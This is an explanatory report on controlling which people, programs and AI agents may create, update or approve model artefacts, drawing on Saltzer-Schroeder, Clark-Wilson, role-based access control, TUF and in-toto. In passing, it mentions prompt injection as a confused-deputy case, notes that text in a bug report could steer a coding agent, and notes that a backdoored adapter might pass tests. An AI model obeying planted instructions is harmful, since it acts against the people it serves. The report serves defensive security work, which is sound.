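# Workflow identity: deciding in advance which people and AI agents may create, update or approve model artefacts

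## Model artefacts, pipelines and the identities that act on them

Workflow identity, in machine learning, means deciding before work begins which people and programs may create, change or approve the parts of a model, and how each of them must prove who it is. It belongs to identity and access management, an older branch of computer security that organisations use to decide who can open a payroll file or reset a colleague's password. Access is harder to manage in machine learning because a model's behaviour depends on many files besides its source code, and because programs now do much of the work on those files, including programs in which a language model picks the next action. Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in October 2026 an attacker with several stolen access tokens for LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to language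 models, used one to trigger a malicious release and another to approve it.

Much of the subject predates AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on public comments about identity for AI agents and described many of the problems as ones that identity systems have had for decades.

### What counts as a model artefact

A model artefact is a stored file or setting that determines how a model behaves. The obvious example is the weights, the numbers that training produces and the model uses to turn an input into an output. An adapter is a much smaller file of extra weights, trained on top of a model that is left unchanged. Training data and the training configuration are also artefacts because they shape the next set of weights. Two artefacts are easier to overlook. The evaluation threshold is the score a new model must reach before release, and the system prompt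 is the set of instructions that the serving software places before every user's message.

A change to any of these can change the deployed system, but at different times. An edited system prompt takes effect at the next request. Replacement weights take effect when the servers next load them. Altered training examples have no effect until the next training run, after which their influence is in the weights, where nobody can read it directly. A lowered threshold leaves the current model unchanged but lets a worse one through later. If the threshold is 90 per cent and a candidate scores 88, someone can make it pass by editing one number, when the team might otherwise spend a fortnight improving the data.

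In the NIST guidance *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to a blurring of the boundary between code and data. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the code that makes a decision. Model weights do the job of code but are stored as data, and Booth and colleagues warn, in general terms and without citing an incident, that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. They therefore extend the rules for storing code to models, weights, pipelines and reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. They also recommend storing weights separately from training data, and reward models separately from both.

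If inspecting the finished file gives only weak evidence, a team has to rely on provenance, the record of how, from what and by whom an artefact was made. That record is of little use unless the team controls who can write the artefact. This report always uses "artefact" for the thing itself, whereas Booth and colleagues use "artifact" for a piece of evidence that a team followed a secure practice, such as an attestation (a signed statement) about a dataset's origin.

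### From data to release

A pipeline is the mostly automated series of steps that turns code and data into a released model or package. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides the work into nine stages: planning, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development, continuous integration (the automatic testing and merging of changes), continuous deployment, continuous training, serving and monitoring. For questions of identity, it is enough to follow data, training, evaluation, registry and release. The examples from here on use an invented team.

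The team's company uses a language model to answer customers' billing questions. Each month the team fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An engineer gathers recent conversations, strips out personal details and saves the result as a dataset. A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and tests software, drafts most of the scripts for this cleaning. A training job on rented machines then reads the dataset, the base weights and the configuration, and produces an adapter.

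An evaluation lead maintains a set of test questions and the passing threshold, and software then tests the new adapter against them. The training job uploads the adapter to a model registry, which stores model versions and records the status of each. The new version stays there until a release manager looks at the scores and approves it or sends it back. Deployment software copies the approved version to the servers. Customer complaints go into the following month's dataset, so the pipeline is a loop, and a bad example in one month's data can affect later months too.

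OpenSSF also maps staff to the nine stages. A product security engineer appears at all of them, the engineer who puts models into production at six, and the data engineer only at data engineering. The map includes only people, so it omits the program that writes new weights during continuous training, which OpenSSF describes as the automation of data ingestion, retraining, validation and redeployment. Guarding a single stage would not be enough, because the guide lists supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component or tool that the team relies on, as a threat at every stage except monitoring.

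### Identification, authentication and authorization

In security engineering, a principal is any party that a system can identify and grant rights to, whether a person, a job or an agent. When a request reaches the registry, identification establishes which principal is named as the sender, authentication checks that the sender is that principal, and authorization determines whether that principal may take the requested action on that artefact. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for NIST, keeps these steps separate for AI agents too, with questions about what information an agent's identity should contain, what would count as strong authentication, and how to limit the agent's rights.

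When the training job uploads to the registry, its request includes the job's name. The name is identification and proves nothing, so the job must also prove its identity with a credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token. If the credential is a private key, the registry sends a fresh random number, the job signs it with the key, and the registry checks the signature against the matching public key, which it already has. The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature because the next number will be different.

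Many systems use a bearer token instead, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The registry checks that a trusted issuer signed the token and that it has not expired. This check does not tie the token to the sender, so a thief who copies it can pass as the training job.

Authorization comes last and works like a lookup in a list of permitted triples, each consisting of a principal, an action and an artefact. In the example, five parties request changes: the engineer, the evaluation lead, the release manager, the training job and the agent. With three rights and the six kinds of artefact described above, there are 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible triples, most of which should not be on the list. The usual guide is least privilege, which gives each principal only the rights its work requires. In the 2024 guidance, Booth and colleagues recommend it for training pipelines and registries. For weights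 they go further, recommending only indirect access and advising readers to consider barring people from them altogether.

The repair depends on which check failed. After a theft, the team must revoke the stolen credential. If a correctly authenticated engineer accidentally overwrites the production model, new credentials will not help, and the team must revise the list of permissions instead.

### The rights to create, update and approve

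The best-developed public rules for these rights concern source code. Under the *Source* requirements of the SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the system that hosts the code must let an organisation specify who may create or update a branch (a line of development) and who may approve changes. These distinctions also apply fairly well to models.

Creating means adding a new version, while updating can mean pointing an existing name to a different version. In SLSA, a saved revision never changes, and its identifier is often a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. The branch name "main", however, can point to different revisions over time. A registry can work the same way, with version 14 staying fixed while the label "production" moves from version 13 to version 14. In that design, the right to create is fairly harmless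 because a new upload reaches nobody until a label points to it, so the main risk lies in the right to move the label.

Approval is the decision that a version is fit for use, and it has to apply to that version's exact content. If the release manager approves "the August model" by name and the training job can still overwrite the file under that name, customers may get a model that no one approved. SLSA prevents this for code by requiring that approval cover the final revision, including any edits made during the review, and by making each approval valid only in the place the reviewer approved it for.

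If one principal can both create and approve model artefacts, a single mistake or stolen credential is enough to get a bad artefact to customers. Granting the rights to separate principals means an attacker needs both credentials, or one credential and a careless reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two principals are independent, since two tokens on the same laptop are likely to be lost or stolen together.

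Separation is also harder for small teams. SLSA's highest level for source code requires two different trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, which a small team will struggle to do when its release manager is away for a week. The team may be tempted to give a second person the approval right "just in case", and doing this a few times can undo the separation.

### What people, programs and agents hold

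A human account belongs to a named person, who typically logs in with a password and a second proof, such as a code or a hardware key. The software then usually issues a token so that the person does not have to log in again for each action. This is often a bearer token, which means that anyone who steals it can use the account without the second proof.

A service account belongs to a program, which may run when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. Teams have therefore commonly given the program a long-lasting key, stored in a file or a settings page. The alternative is a workload identity, which a system issues to a running job based on evidence of what the job is and where it runs. SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST is considering for agents, is a framework for issuing these identities in cryptographic form.

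An AI agent is also a program and could hold either kind of credential. It differs in that its next action depends partly on what it has just read. In the architecture that Booth and colleagues describe in the 2026 draft, an agent takes instructions, uses them to fetch further material, processes the results and may then act. An agent also tends to work for somebody, such as an engineer. The engineer may lend it limited rights through OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that carry specific permissions. If the system records both parties, this is delegation. The engineer may instead start the agent in a session that already holds the engineer's own token. The registry's log will then attribute every action to the engineer, which defeats one of the draft's aims, that access systems should be able to tell agents from people.

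SLSA defines a "trusted robot" as automation that an organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no single person can influence. A training job can meet that definition if the team protects its scripts. The coding agent fits less easily, since a stranger's text in a bug report might steer it without changing its code.

### What "in advance" requires

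Deciding in advance means that a rule exists before a request arrives and that the system receiving the request enforces the rule, whatever the requester believes or intends. SLSA makes the organisation that owns the code responsible for both. The organisation sets the process for making changes and administers the technical controls that enforce it.

Many arrangements have only the first part. A company handbook may forbid engineers to publish a model without sign-off, while the publishing key sits in a folder they can all open. An instruction in an agent's system prompt, such as "never upload without asking", is the same sort of rule. The agent may well follow it every time, but the registry would still accept an upload made without asking.

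Someone must be able to change the rules, and in SLSA that is the administrator, a human who can modify security policies and even the recorded history. The right to edit the list of permissions therefore outranks every permission on it. If an organisation switches a control off, SLSA lets it claim that control's protection again only from a new starting revision after the control is back on. Anyone who checks can then see the lapse, but this rule does not prevent it.

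Agents raise a further problem, which may be the hardest in the subject. In the 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the agent is given broad rights, the advance decision restricts very little. With narrow rights, it keeps stopping to ask for permission, and people who get the same request many times a day stop reading it.

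### What the example team needs

| Party | Kind of principal | What it needs to do each month |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Person | Save a dataset, edit the training configuration, start a run |
| Evaluation lead | Person | Maintain the test questions and threshold, read outputs and scores |
| Release manager | Person | Read scores and history, approve a version or withdraw it |
| Training job | Program | Read the dataset, base weights and configuration; upload one adapter |
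| Coding agent | AI agent | Read the code, run tests, propose changes to the scripts |
| Registry | Program | Store versions, check requests, record who did what, pass the approved version to deployment |

Some parties can affect artefacts or decisions they have no rights over, although their needs look modest and hardly overlap on paper. The coding agent can affect the weights because it writes the script that cleans the training data. The evaluation lead, who has no right to approve a release, can still decide the outcome by moving the threshold. The table assigns the system prompt to no one. The quickest way to get all six parties working is to give them one shared key with full rights instead of separate roles, but then no one could tell from the registry whether an approval came from the release manager or the coding agent.

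## Roles and separated duties in place of shared credentials, from 1975

The objections to a single shared, all-powerful credential are about fifty years old. In 1975, many widely used commercial computers could not stop a determined user from reading every file. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial from that year, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offered eight principles for designing more secure systems. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early time-sharing system.

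One of the eight principles was least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder valued mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a right. If only the training job can upload adapters, an investigator tracing a bad adapter starts with one principal instead of five.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it with a bank's safe-deposit box, and with a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The owner can keep the keys apart and make a different person, program or organisation responsible for each, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder also give the example of a file that can be changed only if two users agree. Owners had to program such a control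 themselves, and only a few advanced systems of the time let them.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that is not on a list of permissions. An administrator who forgets to list a permission will probably get a complaint the same day, but one who forgets to list a prohibition may never hear about it. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight principles as warnings drawn from experience and did not try to measure how much each one helps.

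### Clark and Wilson's triples

Two keys are useful only if somebody has decided which operations need them, and bookkeepers had long made such decisions. The clerk who orders goods should not also confirm the delivery and pay the invoice, because that clerk could pay for goods that never arrived. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into a model for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*.

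They argued that security research had concentrated on keeping secrets, while most businesses care more about whether their records are right. *Commercial Security* notes in its account of the model that a company can test this by counting the stock in the warehouse and comparing the total with the database. The website Softpanorama objects that the contrast was too sharp, since the view they called military was not pervasive even in the military. The paper prompted a workshop that October to lay the groundwork for a model of integrity, as recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

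In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important records only by running a procedure that somebody has certified to turn valid records into other valid records. Each permission is a triple of a user, a procedure and the set of data that the procedure may use for that user. A clerk who may post invoices through the invoicing program therefore may not open the invoice file in a text editor. In the billing-assistant team, the triple (engineer, cleaning script, {raw conversations, August dataset}) would let the engineer build the dataset with the script but not edit a line by hand.

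Clark and Wilson added rules about the triples, and four of them bear on machine learning:

- The list of triples as a whole must respect separation of duties.
- Every procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
- A procedure that takes in unchecked data, such as whatever customers type, must convert it into valid data or reject it.
- Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

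The rule about certifiers partly solves the problem of the administrator who can rewrite the permissions. A dishonest certifier can still approve a bad procedure, but somebody else has to run it.

The model's weak point is certification. It relies heavily on trusted programs, and a certificate covers only the version that someone examined. That may be tolerable for a ledger program that changes twice a year, but the example team's cleaning script might change several times a week because a coding agent drafts most of it, and each new version would need its own certificate. There is also evidence that the rules are stricter than necessary. Nash and Poland found that a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible integrity policy, including separation of duties, yet failed the Clark-Wilson rules.

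### Hardy's confused deputy

Permissions can also go wrong when a program acts on somebody's behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record statistics on how people used the language. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

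Every check had worked as designed. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking for the name of the billing file would have missed the other sensitive files in SYSX, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people who had a right to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

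Hardy's own solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, so the problem does not arise. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

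A Clark-Wilson triple would have solved only part of the problem. If the entry for this user and the compiler had covered only the statistics file and the user's own files, the request to write to the billing file would have failed. But the user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the destination for debugging output, because the compiler needs access to it on every run. Hardy seems to have expected this reply, and reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too.

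The example team could have the same problem. Its engineer cannot upload adapters but can start a training run and edit its configuration. If the configuration accepts any registry location for the run's log, the engineer can make the training job upload a file to where adapters are stored, and the registry will record a permitted upload by the training job. A more recent example of a confused deputy is an AI agent that obeys instructions an attacker has planted in a document, which is called prompt injection.

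### Roles, stated formally

Lists of individual permissions become hard to maintain as people join, leave and change jobs. In role-based access control, an administrator grants permissions to a role, which represents a job, and then assigns people to that role. The method also draws partly on accounting practice, and an early paper on it, *Role-Based Access Controls*, lists Clark and Wilson first in its references. The usual formal version has four sets and two relations.

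- *U* is the set of users, which here includes programs and agents.
- *R* is the set of roles.
- *P* is the set of permissions, each one a pair of an action and an artefact, such as (approve, adapter).
- *S* is the set of sessions. A session begins when a user logs in and belongs to that user alone.
- *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* is the user assignment. It contains the pair (*u*, *r*) if user *u* holds role *r*.
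- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* is the permission assignment. It contains (*p*, *r*) if role *r* carries permission *p*.

A user need not activate all their roles at once. Each session *s* has a set of active roles, *active*(*s*), drawn from the roles that *UA* assigns to the session's user. The system allows an action in *s* if at least one role in *active*(*s*) has permission for it.

Suppose the example team grows to four engineers who each need the same four permissions. Direct grants would take 4 × 4 = 16 entries. A role takes eight, four in *UA* and four in *PA*, and when an engineer leaves, the administrator deletes one *UA* entry.

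Separation of duties becomes a constraint on these sets. Take a set of conflicting roles *X* and a limit *n* of at least 2. Static separation of duty requires that every user hold fewer than *n* of the roles in *X*:

|{*r* ∈ *X* : (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA*}| < *n* for every user *u*.

Dynamic separation of duty lets a user hold the conflicting roles but restricts what is active at one time:

|*X* ∩ *active*(*s*)| < *n* for every session *s*.

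With *X* = {evaluation lead, release manager} and *n* = 2, the static rule prevents anyone from holding both jobs. The dynamic rule lets one person hold both, but they must log in separately to do each.

### The example team's permission matrix

The permission assignment for the billing assistant fits in a small table. Each column is a role, and a dash means the registry refuses every request to create, update or approve. The table omits reading rights.

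| Artefact | Engineer | Evaluation lead | Release manager | Training job | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | create | – | approve | – | – |
| Adapter | – | – | approve | create | – |
| Training data | create | approve | – | – | – |
| Training configuration | update | approve | – | – | – |
| Evaluation threshold | – | update | approve | – | – |
| System prompt | update | – | approve | – | – |

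The matrix allows 12 of the 90 possible triples, and no role both makes and approves the same artefact. The evaluation lead approves what goes into training, partly because the person who keeps the test questions is well placed to notice if any have leaked into the training data. The release manager approves whatever reaches customers and any change to the threshold, so the evaluation lead can no longer decide a release by moving the threshold. Nobody can update an adapter, since a corrected adapter is a new version. The coding agent's column is empty because the agent only proposes changes to scripts, which are ordinary source code, so its influence on the training data depends on how carefully the engineer reads those changes.

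The static rule forbids the evaluation lead from standing in while the release manager takes a fortnight's holiday. The dynamic rule allows it but leaves a gap. The evaluation lead could propose lowering the threshold from 90 to 88 in the morning, then log out, log back in as release manager and approve the change. Neither session would have both roles active, so neither would break the rule. To prevent this, the registry must keep each version's history and check that the version's approver is not its author. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy of this sort, in commercial use, that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not implement on their own.

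### One key for everyone

The team, short of time, might replace all this with a single key that grants every permission, and copy it onto three laptops, into the training job's settings and into the coding agent's environment.

The team first loses the ability to tell who did what. Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal the "unit of accountability", and they call a principal that several individuals use a "protection group". The registry's log records that version 14 was approved with the team key, so any of the key's five holders could have approved it. Times and network addresses might narrow the search, but an agent running on the engineer's laptop has the same address as the engineer.

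The team can also no longer withdraw one party's rights without affecting the others. When the engineer leaves, the team can shut that person out only by replacing the key everywhere at once, and if someone forgets to replace it in the training job, the overnight run fails. A team might understandably put this off until after the next release.

The shared key also violates least privilege, because it opens all 90 triples and takes the coding agent from no rights over artefacts to 18. It is also easier to steal because it is stored in five places. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, and any one copy gives full access.

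The check that the approver is not the author also stops working, because everyone who uses the shared credential appears in the registry as the same principal. If the registry applies the rule strictly, it will block every release. The team will then have to switch the rule off and rely on habit to ensure that someone other than the author approves each release, which the registry cannot confirm.

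### What a shared store does to two approvals

Separate accounts restore the check, but they protect against theft only to the extent that an attacker must steal each one separately. Suppose each of two approvers has a 2 per cent chance of having a credential stolen in a given year, and one theft does not make the other more likely. The chance that both credentials are stolen that year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

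If both credentials are kept in one password store with a 1 per cent chance of a breach in the year, the risk is at least 1 per cent, 25 times the earlier figure, because anyone who breaks into the store gets both. Including the chance that the store is not breached but both credentials are stolen some other way, the risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004, or about 1.04 per cent. The same calculation for other numbers of approvers gives the following.

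| Chance that an attacker gets every approval needed | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept apart | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| Credentials also in one store | 2.98% | 1.04% | 1.00% |

A second approver cuts the risk fifty-fold when the credentials are kept apart, but only about threefold when they are in a shared store. A third approver makes almost no difference in the shared store, so a team using one would do better to move one credential out of it than to recruit another approver.

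These percentages are invented, and few teams could estimate their own. The figure of 0.04 per cent may be too low, because the two thefts are rarely fully independent, even without a shared store. One convincing email may fool both approvers, or one administrator may be able to reset both passwords. The figure may also be too high, because two thefts in the same year need not overlap. If the team revokes the credential stolen in March before the theft in November, the attacker never holds both. The 1 per cent for the store needs no such reduction, because a breach there yields both credentials together.

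### The case for sharing, and emergency accounts

Teams usually have reasons for sharing keys. A new engineer with the team key can start work that morning, whereas somebody has to design roles, assign them and fix any missing entries. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles because people must be able to apply protection routinely and correctly. If everyone works around a careful scheme, it may well be worse than a crude one they follow.

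Small teams struggle to follow a rule like SLSA's two-party review whenever somebody is away, and one person working alone cannot separate duties at all. A second account for the same person, with its credential stored elsewhere, would make theft harder but would not guard against that person's own mistakes.

A shared key also helps in emergencies. If the billing assistant starts promising refunds that the company does not owe while the release manager is asleep at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, whoever notices can fix it.

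Teams usually handle emergencies with a special account, often called a break-glass account, whose credential stays sealed until somebody needs it. The person who opens it first logs in under their own name and gives a reason. Opening it alerts the rest of the team, and the access expires after perhaps an hour. Somebody else reviews the session the next day, and the team replaces the credential. The log still connects each action to a person, which a shared key cannot do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, the term for part of this arrangement is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgement.

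An emergency account still lets people bypass the matrix, with their actions recorded rather than prevented. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records because a clever attacker can erase the traces of a break-in, so the log has to be somewhere the emergency account cannot alter. The account can also have far fewer permissions than the shared key it replaces. To stop the bad refunds, it needs only the right to move the "production" label back to a version that the release manager has already approved. If the team uses the account every week, the matrix is probably wrong.

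### Bank supervisors and the separation of developers from validators

Separate credentials do little good if both people want the model to pass. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) addressed this problem in joint guidance on the quantitative models that banks use for purposes such as estimating credit risk. The guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7, recommends that validation, which checks whether a model performs as intended, generally be done by people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result (OCC, 2011).

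The OCC included users as well as developers because it reasoned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge both groups. A bank was to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. The guidance also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

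However, it was more flexible than a static separation rule. Independence was "not an end in itself", and supervisors were to judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks.

On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still recommends challenge by experts who are independent enough to stay objective, and still warns about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. It omits the sentence about who should generally validate, and says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2011 text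 had already put outcomes above reporting lines.

The supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the example company were a bank, its billing assistant would therefore not be covered, and the bank would have to choose controls under its own risk practices. American Banker complains in *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 text, the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future".

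On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" after the wording of an executive order. The OCC (2026) ranks risk by consequences and by how much agency a bank gives the system. A simple rule-based agent allowed to start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. Uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more independent validation.

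*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that they may adapt the independence of their checks to the use in question. The framework suggests that, before deployment, a bank document who or what may invoke an AI system, which data and systems it may reach and which actions it could take. This record would provide most of a permission matrix.

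## Naming in advance who performs each step, from 2010

A permission matrix works only while the registry enforces it. An intruder who takes over the registry can swap one adapter for another without permission, and the servers that load the file cannot detect the change. Alternatively, each party can sign its own work, and the recipient can check the signatures against a list drawn up beforehand. Overlapping groups of researchers produced three systems based on this idea between 2010 and 2025: The Update Framework, in-toto and gittuf. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, co-wrote the papers on all three.

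### The Update Framework

In August 2008 an attacker broke into a system that Red Hat, a Linux company, used to sign software and got it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because it was stored in custom hardware that nobody could read without physical access. That helped little, because customers' machines accepted anything with that signature and Red Hat had no secure way to make them stop. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key.

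They found that the updaters of the time, the programs that fetch new versions of software, had no principled way to survive the loss of a key. Their replacement, The Update Framework or TUF, has four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

- The *root* role lists the keys that every role may use, including its own.
- The *targets* role lists the files on offer, with the length and hash of each.
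- The *release* role lists the current version of the other signed files, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
- The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short-lived pointer to the latest release file.

An updater starts from the timestamp file and follows the hashes to the release file, the targets file and finally the software. An attacker who steals only the targets keys cannot get a malicious file installed, because the genuine release file has a different hash for the targets file. The attacker would need the targets, release and timestamp keys together, or the root keys. An attacker with only the timestamp key can hide a security fix by replaying old files, but only until one of the other signed files expires.

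In practice, the four roles may give less protection than they appear to. The timestamp role has to sign so often that a program does it, and some projects will automate the release role too. An intruder on a machine that signs for both roles then needs only the targets keys. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend requiring several signatures for the root and targets roles and one key each for the other two.

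They write such a requirement as (*t*, *n*), meaning that at least *t* of the *n* listed keys must sign, and suggest that even a small project can manage (2, 2). With the earlier invented figure of a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft for each key, a (2, 2) rule leaves a risk of 0.04 per cent. Adding a third key holder while still requiring two signatures raises it to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 per cent, because the thief now has three pairs to choose from. But if each holder is away one day in ten, a (2, 2) team cannot sign on 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of days, compared with about 3 per cent for a (2, 3) team. Most teams would probably accept the higher risk of theft to be able to sign on more days.

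The targets role can also delegate by signing a statement that another key may be used to sign for certain files. Samuel and colleagues tried this in a prototype for PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, which then held over 8,000. Each developer could sign only for their own package. The resulting compressed release file was about 460 kilobytes, roughly what the existing, unprotected tool already downloaded on each run.

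To withdraw a delegation, the delegating role signs a new list that omits the delegate's key. Expiry dates limit the damage when an attacker stops updaters from seeing the new list. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp file should expire after a day or two if a project's mirrors synchronise daily. They suggest that the root file could last several years, because each use of the root keys gives a thief another chance to steal them.

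TUF covers only what happens after somebody has decided to publish. Samuel and colleagues assumed that a project's internal processes were secure, so if an intruder tampers with an adapter before the targets role signs for it, the altered adapter will reach every server with valid signatures.

### The in-toto layout

in-toto, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues presented in *in-toto* (2019), covers the work before publication. A project owner writes and signs a *layout*, a file that lists the steps of the pipeline. For each step it gives the public keys that may sign, the number of signers required, and the files that may go in and come out. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a program, signs a record called a *link*. The link contains the hashes of the files before and after, the command, and by-products such as error messages. Before using the result, the recipient checks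 the links against the layout.

Suppose that the head of the billing-assistant team owns the layout and performs none of the steps. The evaluation software gets its own key. The team also appoints a deputy release manager and a security engineer, so that any two of three people can approve a release. A real layout is a JSON file that includes the public keys themselves, but in simplified notation it would look like this:

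```
layout  billing-assistant adapter
owner   head of team             expires  30 September

step train      signers: 1 of {training job}
  inputs    ALLOW dataset, base-weights, configuration
            DISALLOW *
  outputs   CREATE adapter
            DISALLOW *

step evaluate   signers: 1 of {evaluation job}
  inputs    MATCH adapter WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
            ALLOW test-questions, threshold
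            DISALLOW *
  outputs   CREATE scores
            DISALLOW *

step approve    signers: 2 of {release manager, deputy,
                               security engineer}
  inputs    MATCH adapter WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
            MATCH scores WITH PRODUCTS FROM evaluate
            DISALLOW *
  outputs   DISALLOW *

inspection      run by the deployment software
  inputs    MATCH adapter WITH PRODUCTS FROM train
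            DISALLOW *
```

CREATE means that the file must not exist before the step and must exist after it. ALLOW accepts a file by name, whatever its contents. MATCH is stricter and requires the file's hash to equal the one in another step's link. DISALLOW * rejects every file that the lines above it have not accounted for. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend ending every list with it. In working versions of the software, a file that fails its MATCH rule is rejected only by the closing DISALLOW *, so a layout without that line can let a swapped file through.

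The example layout has two weaknesses. First, it accepts the dataset and the threshold by name alone, so verification would still pass if someone poisoned the data or lowered the threshold to 80. The team could fix this by adding steps in which the evaluation lead signs for the dataset and the release manager signs for the threshold, and then replacing ALLOW with MATCH. Second, none of the rules checks the score, so an adapter that scored 88 against a threshold of 90 would pass if two people signed for it. The owner could add an in-toto *inspection*, a command that the recipient runs itself, to compare the score with the threshold.

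### Verifying a release

Here the recipient is the deployment software, which already has the team head's public key from a source other than the registry. It makes the checks below in order before it copies an adapter to the servers. The August release passes. In the last column, a scheduling error reran the training job after the approvals, and a packaging script bundled the new adapter and its link with the old evaluation and approvals. The codes a41f and c07e stand for full hashes.

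| Check | August release | After the second training run |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's signature on the layout is valid | Yes | Yes |
| The layout has not expired | Yes | Yes |
| Training and evaluation each have a link from a permitted key | Yes | Yes |
| Two permitted people signed the approval | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation and approval used the adapter that training produced | a41f = a41f | a41f ≠ c07e, so verification fails |
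| Inspection: the delivered adapter is the one that training produced | a41f = a41f | Not reached |

In the failed run, every party acted within its permissions and every signature is genuine. Nobody has evaluated the new adapter, though it may be fine. The team can ship the old adapter, or test the new one and ask for two new approvals. If the release manager had been the only signer, verification would have stopped one row earlier.

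The damage a thief could do with a stolen key depends on the step. One approver's key is useless alone, because approval requires two. A thief with the evaluation job's key could forge scores, but two people would still have to approve the result based on them. A thief with the training job's key could supply a sabotaged adapter, but it would still have to pass the real tests, which a well-made backdoor might do. The owner's key is the worst to lose because its holder can rewrite the whole list. Torres-Arias and colleagues advise keeping it offline, and an organisation can require several owners' signatures.

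They also examined 30 attacks on software supply chains between January 2010 and January 2019 to see whether in-toto would have caught them. In 23 cases the attacker had no signing key, and they concluded that in-toto would have protected its users in all of them. The outcomes of the other seven depended largely on thresholds. Of three real installations, the one at Datadog, a monitoring company, would have withstood all 30 attacks. A Debian Linux installation in which several organisations independently rebuild each package would have withstood 27, and an installation without thresholds would have withstood 25.

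These totals are probably generous, because in-toto's designers worked them out on paper after the fact, assuming a sound layout and a recipient who always checks it. The gap between the three installations is better evidence, since the same attacks and assumptions apply to each. Much of that gap comes from whether one stolen key was enough for an attack to succeed.

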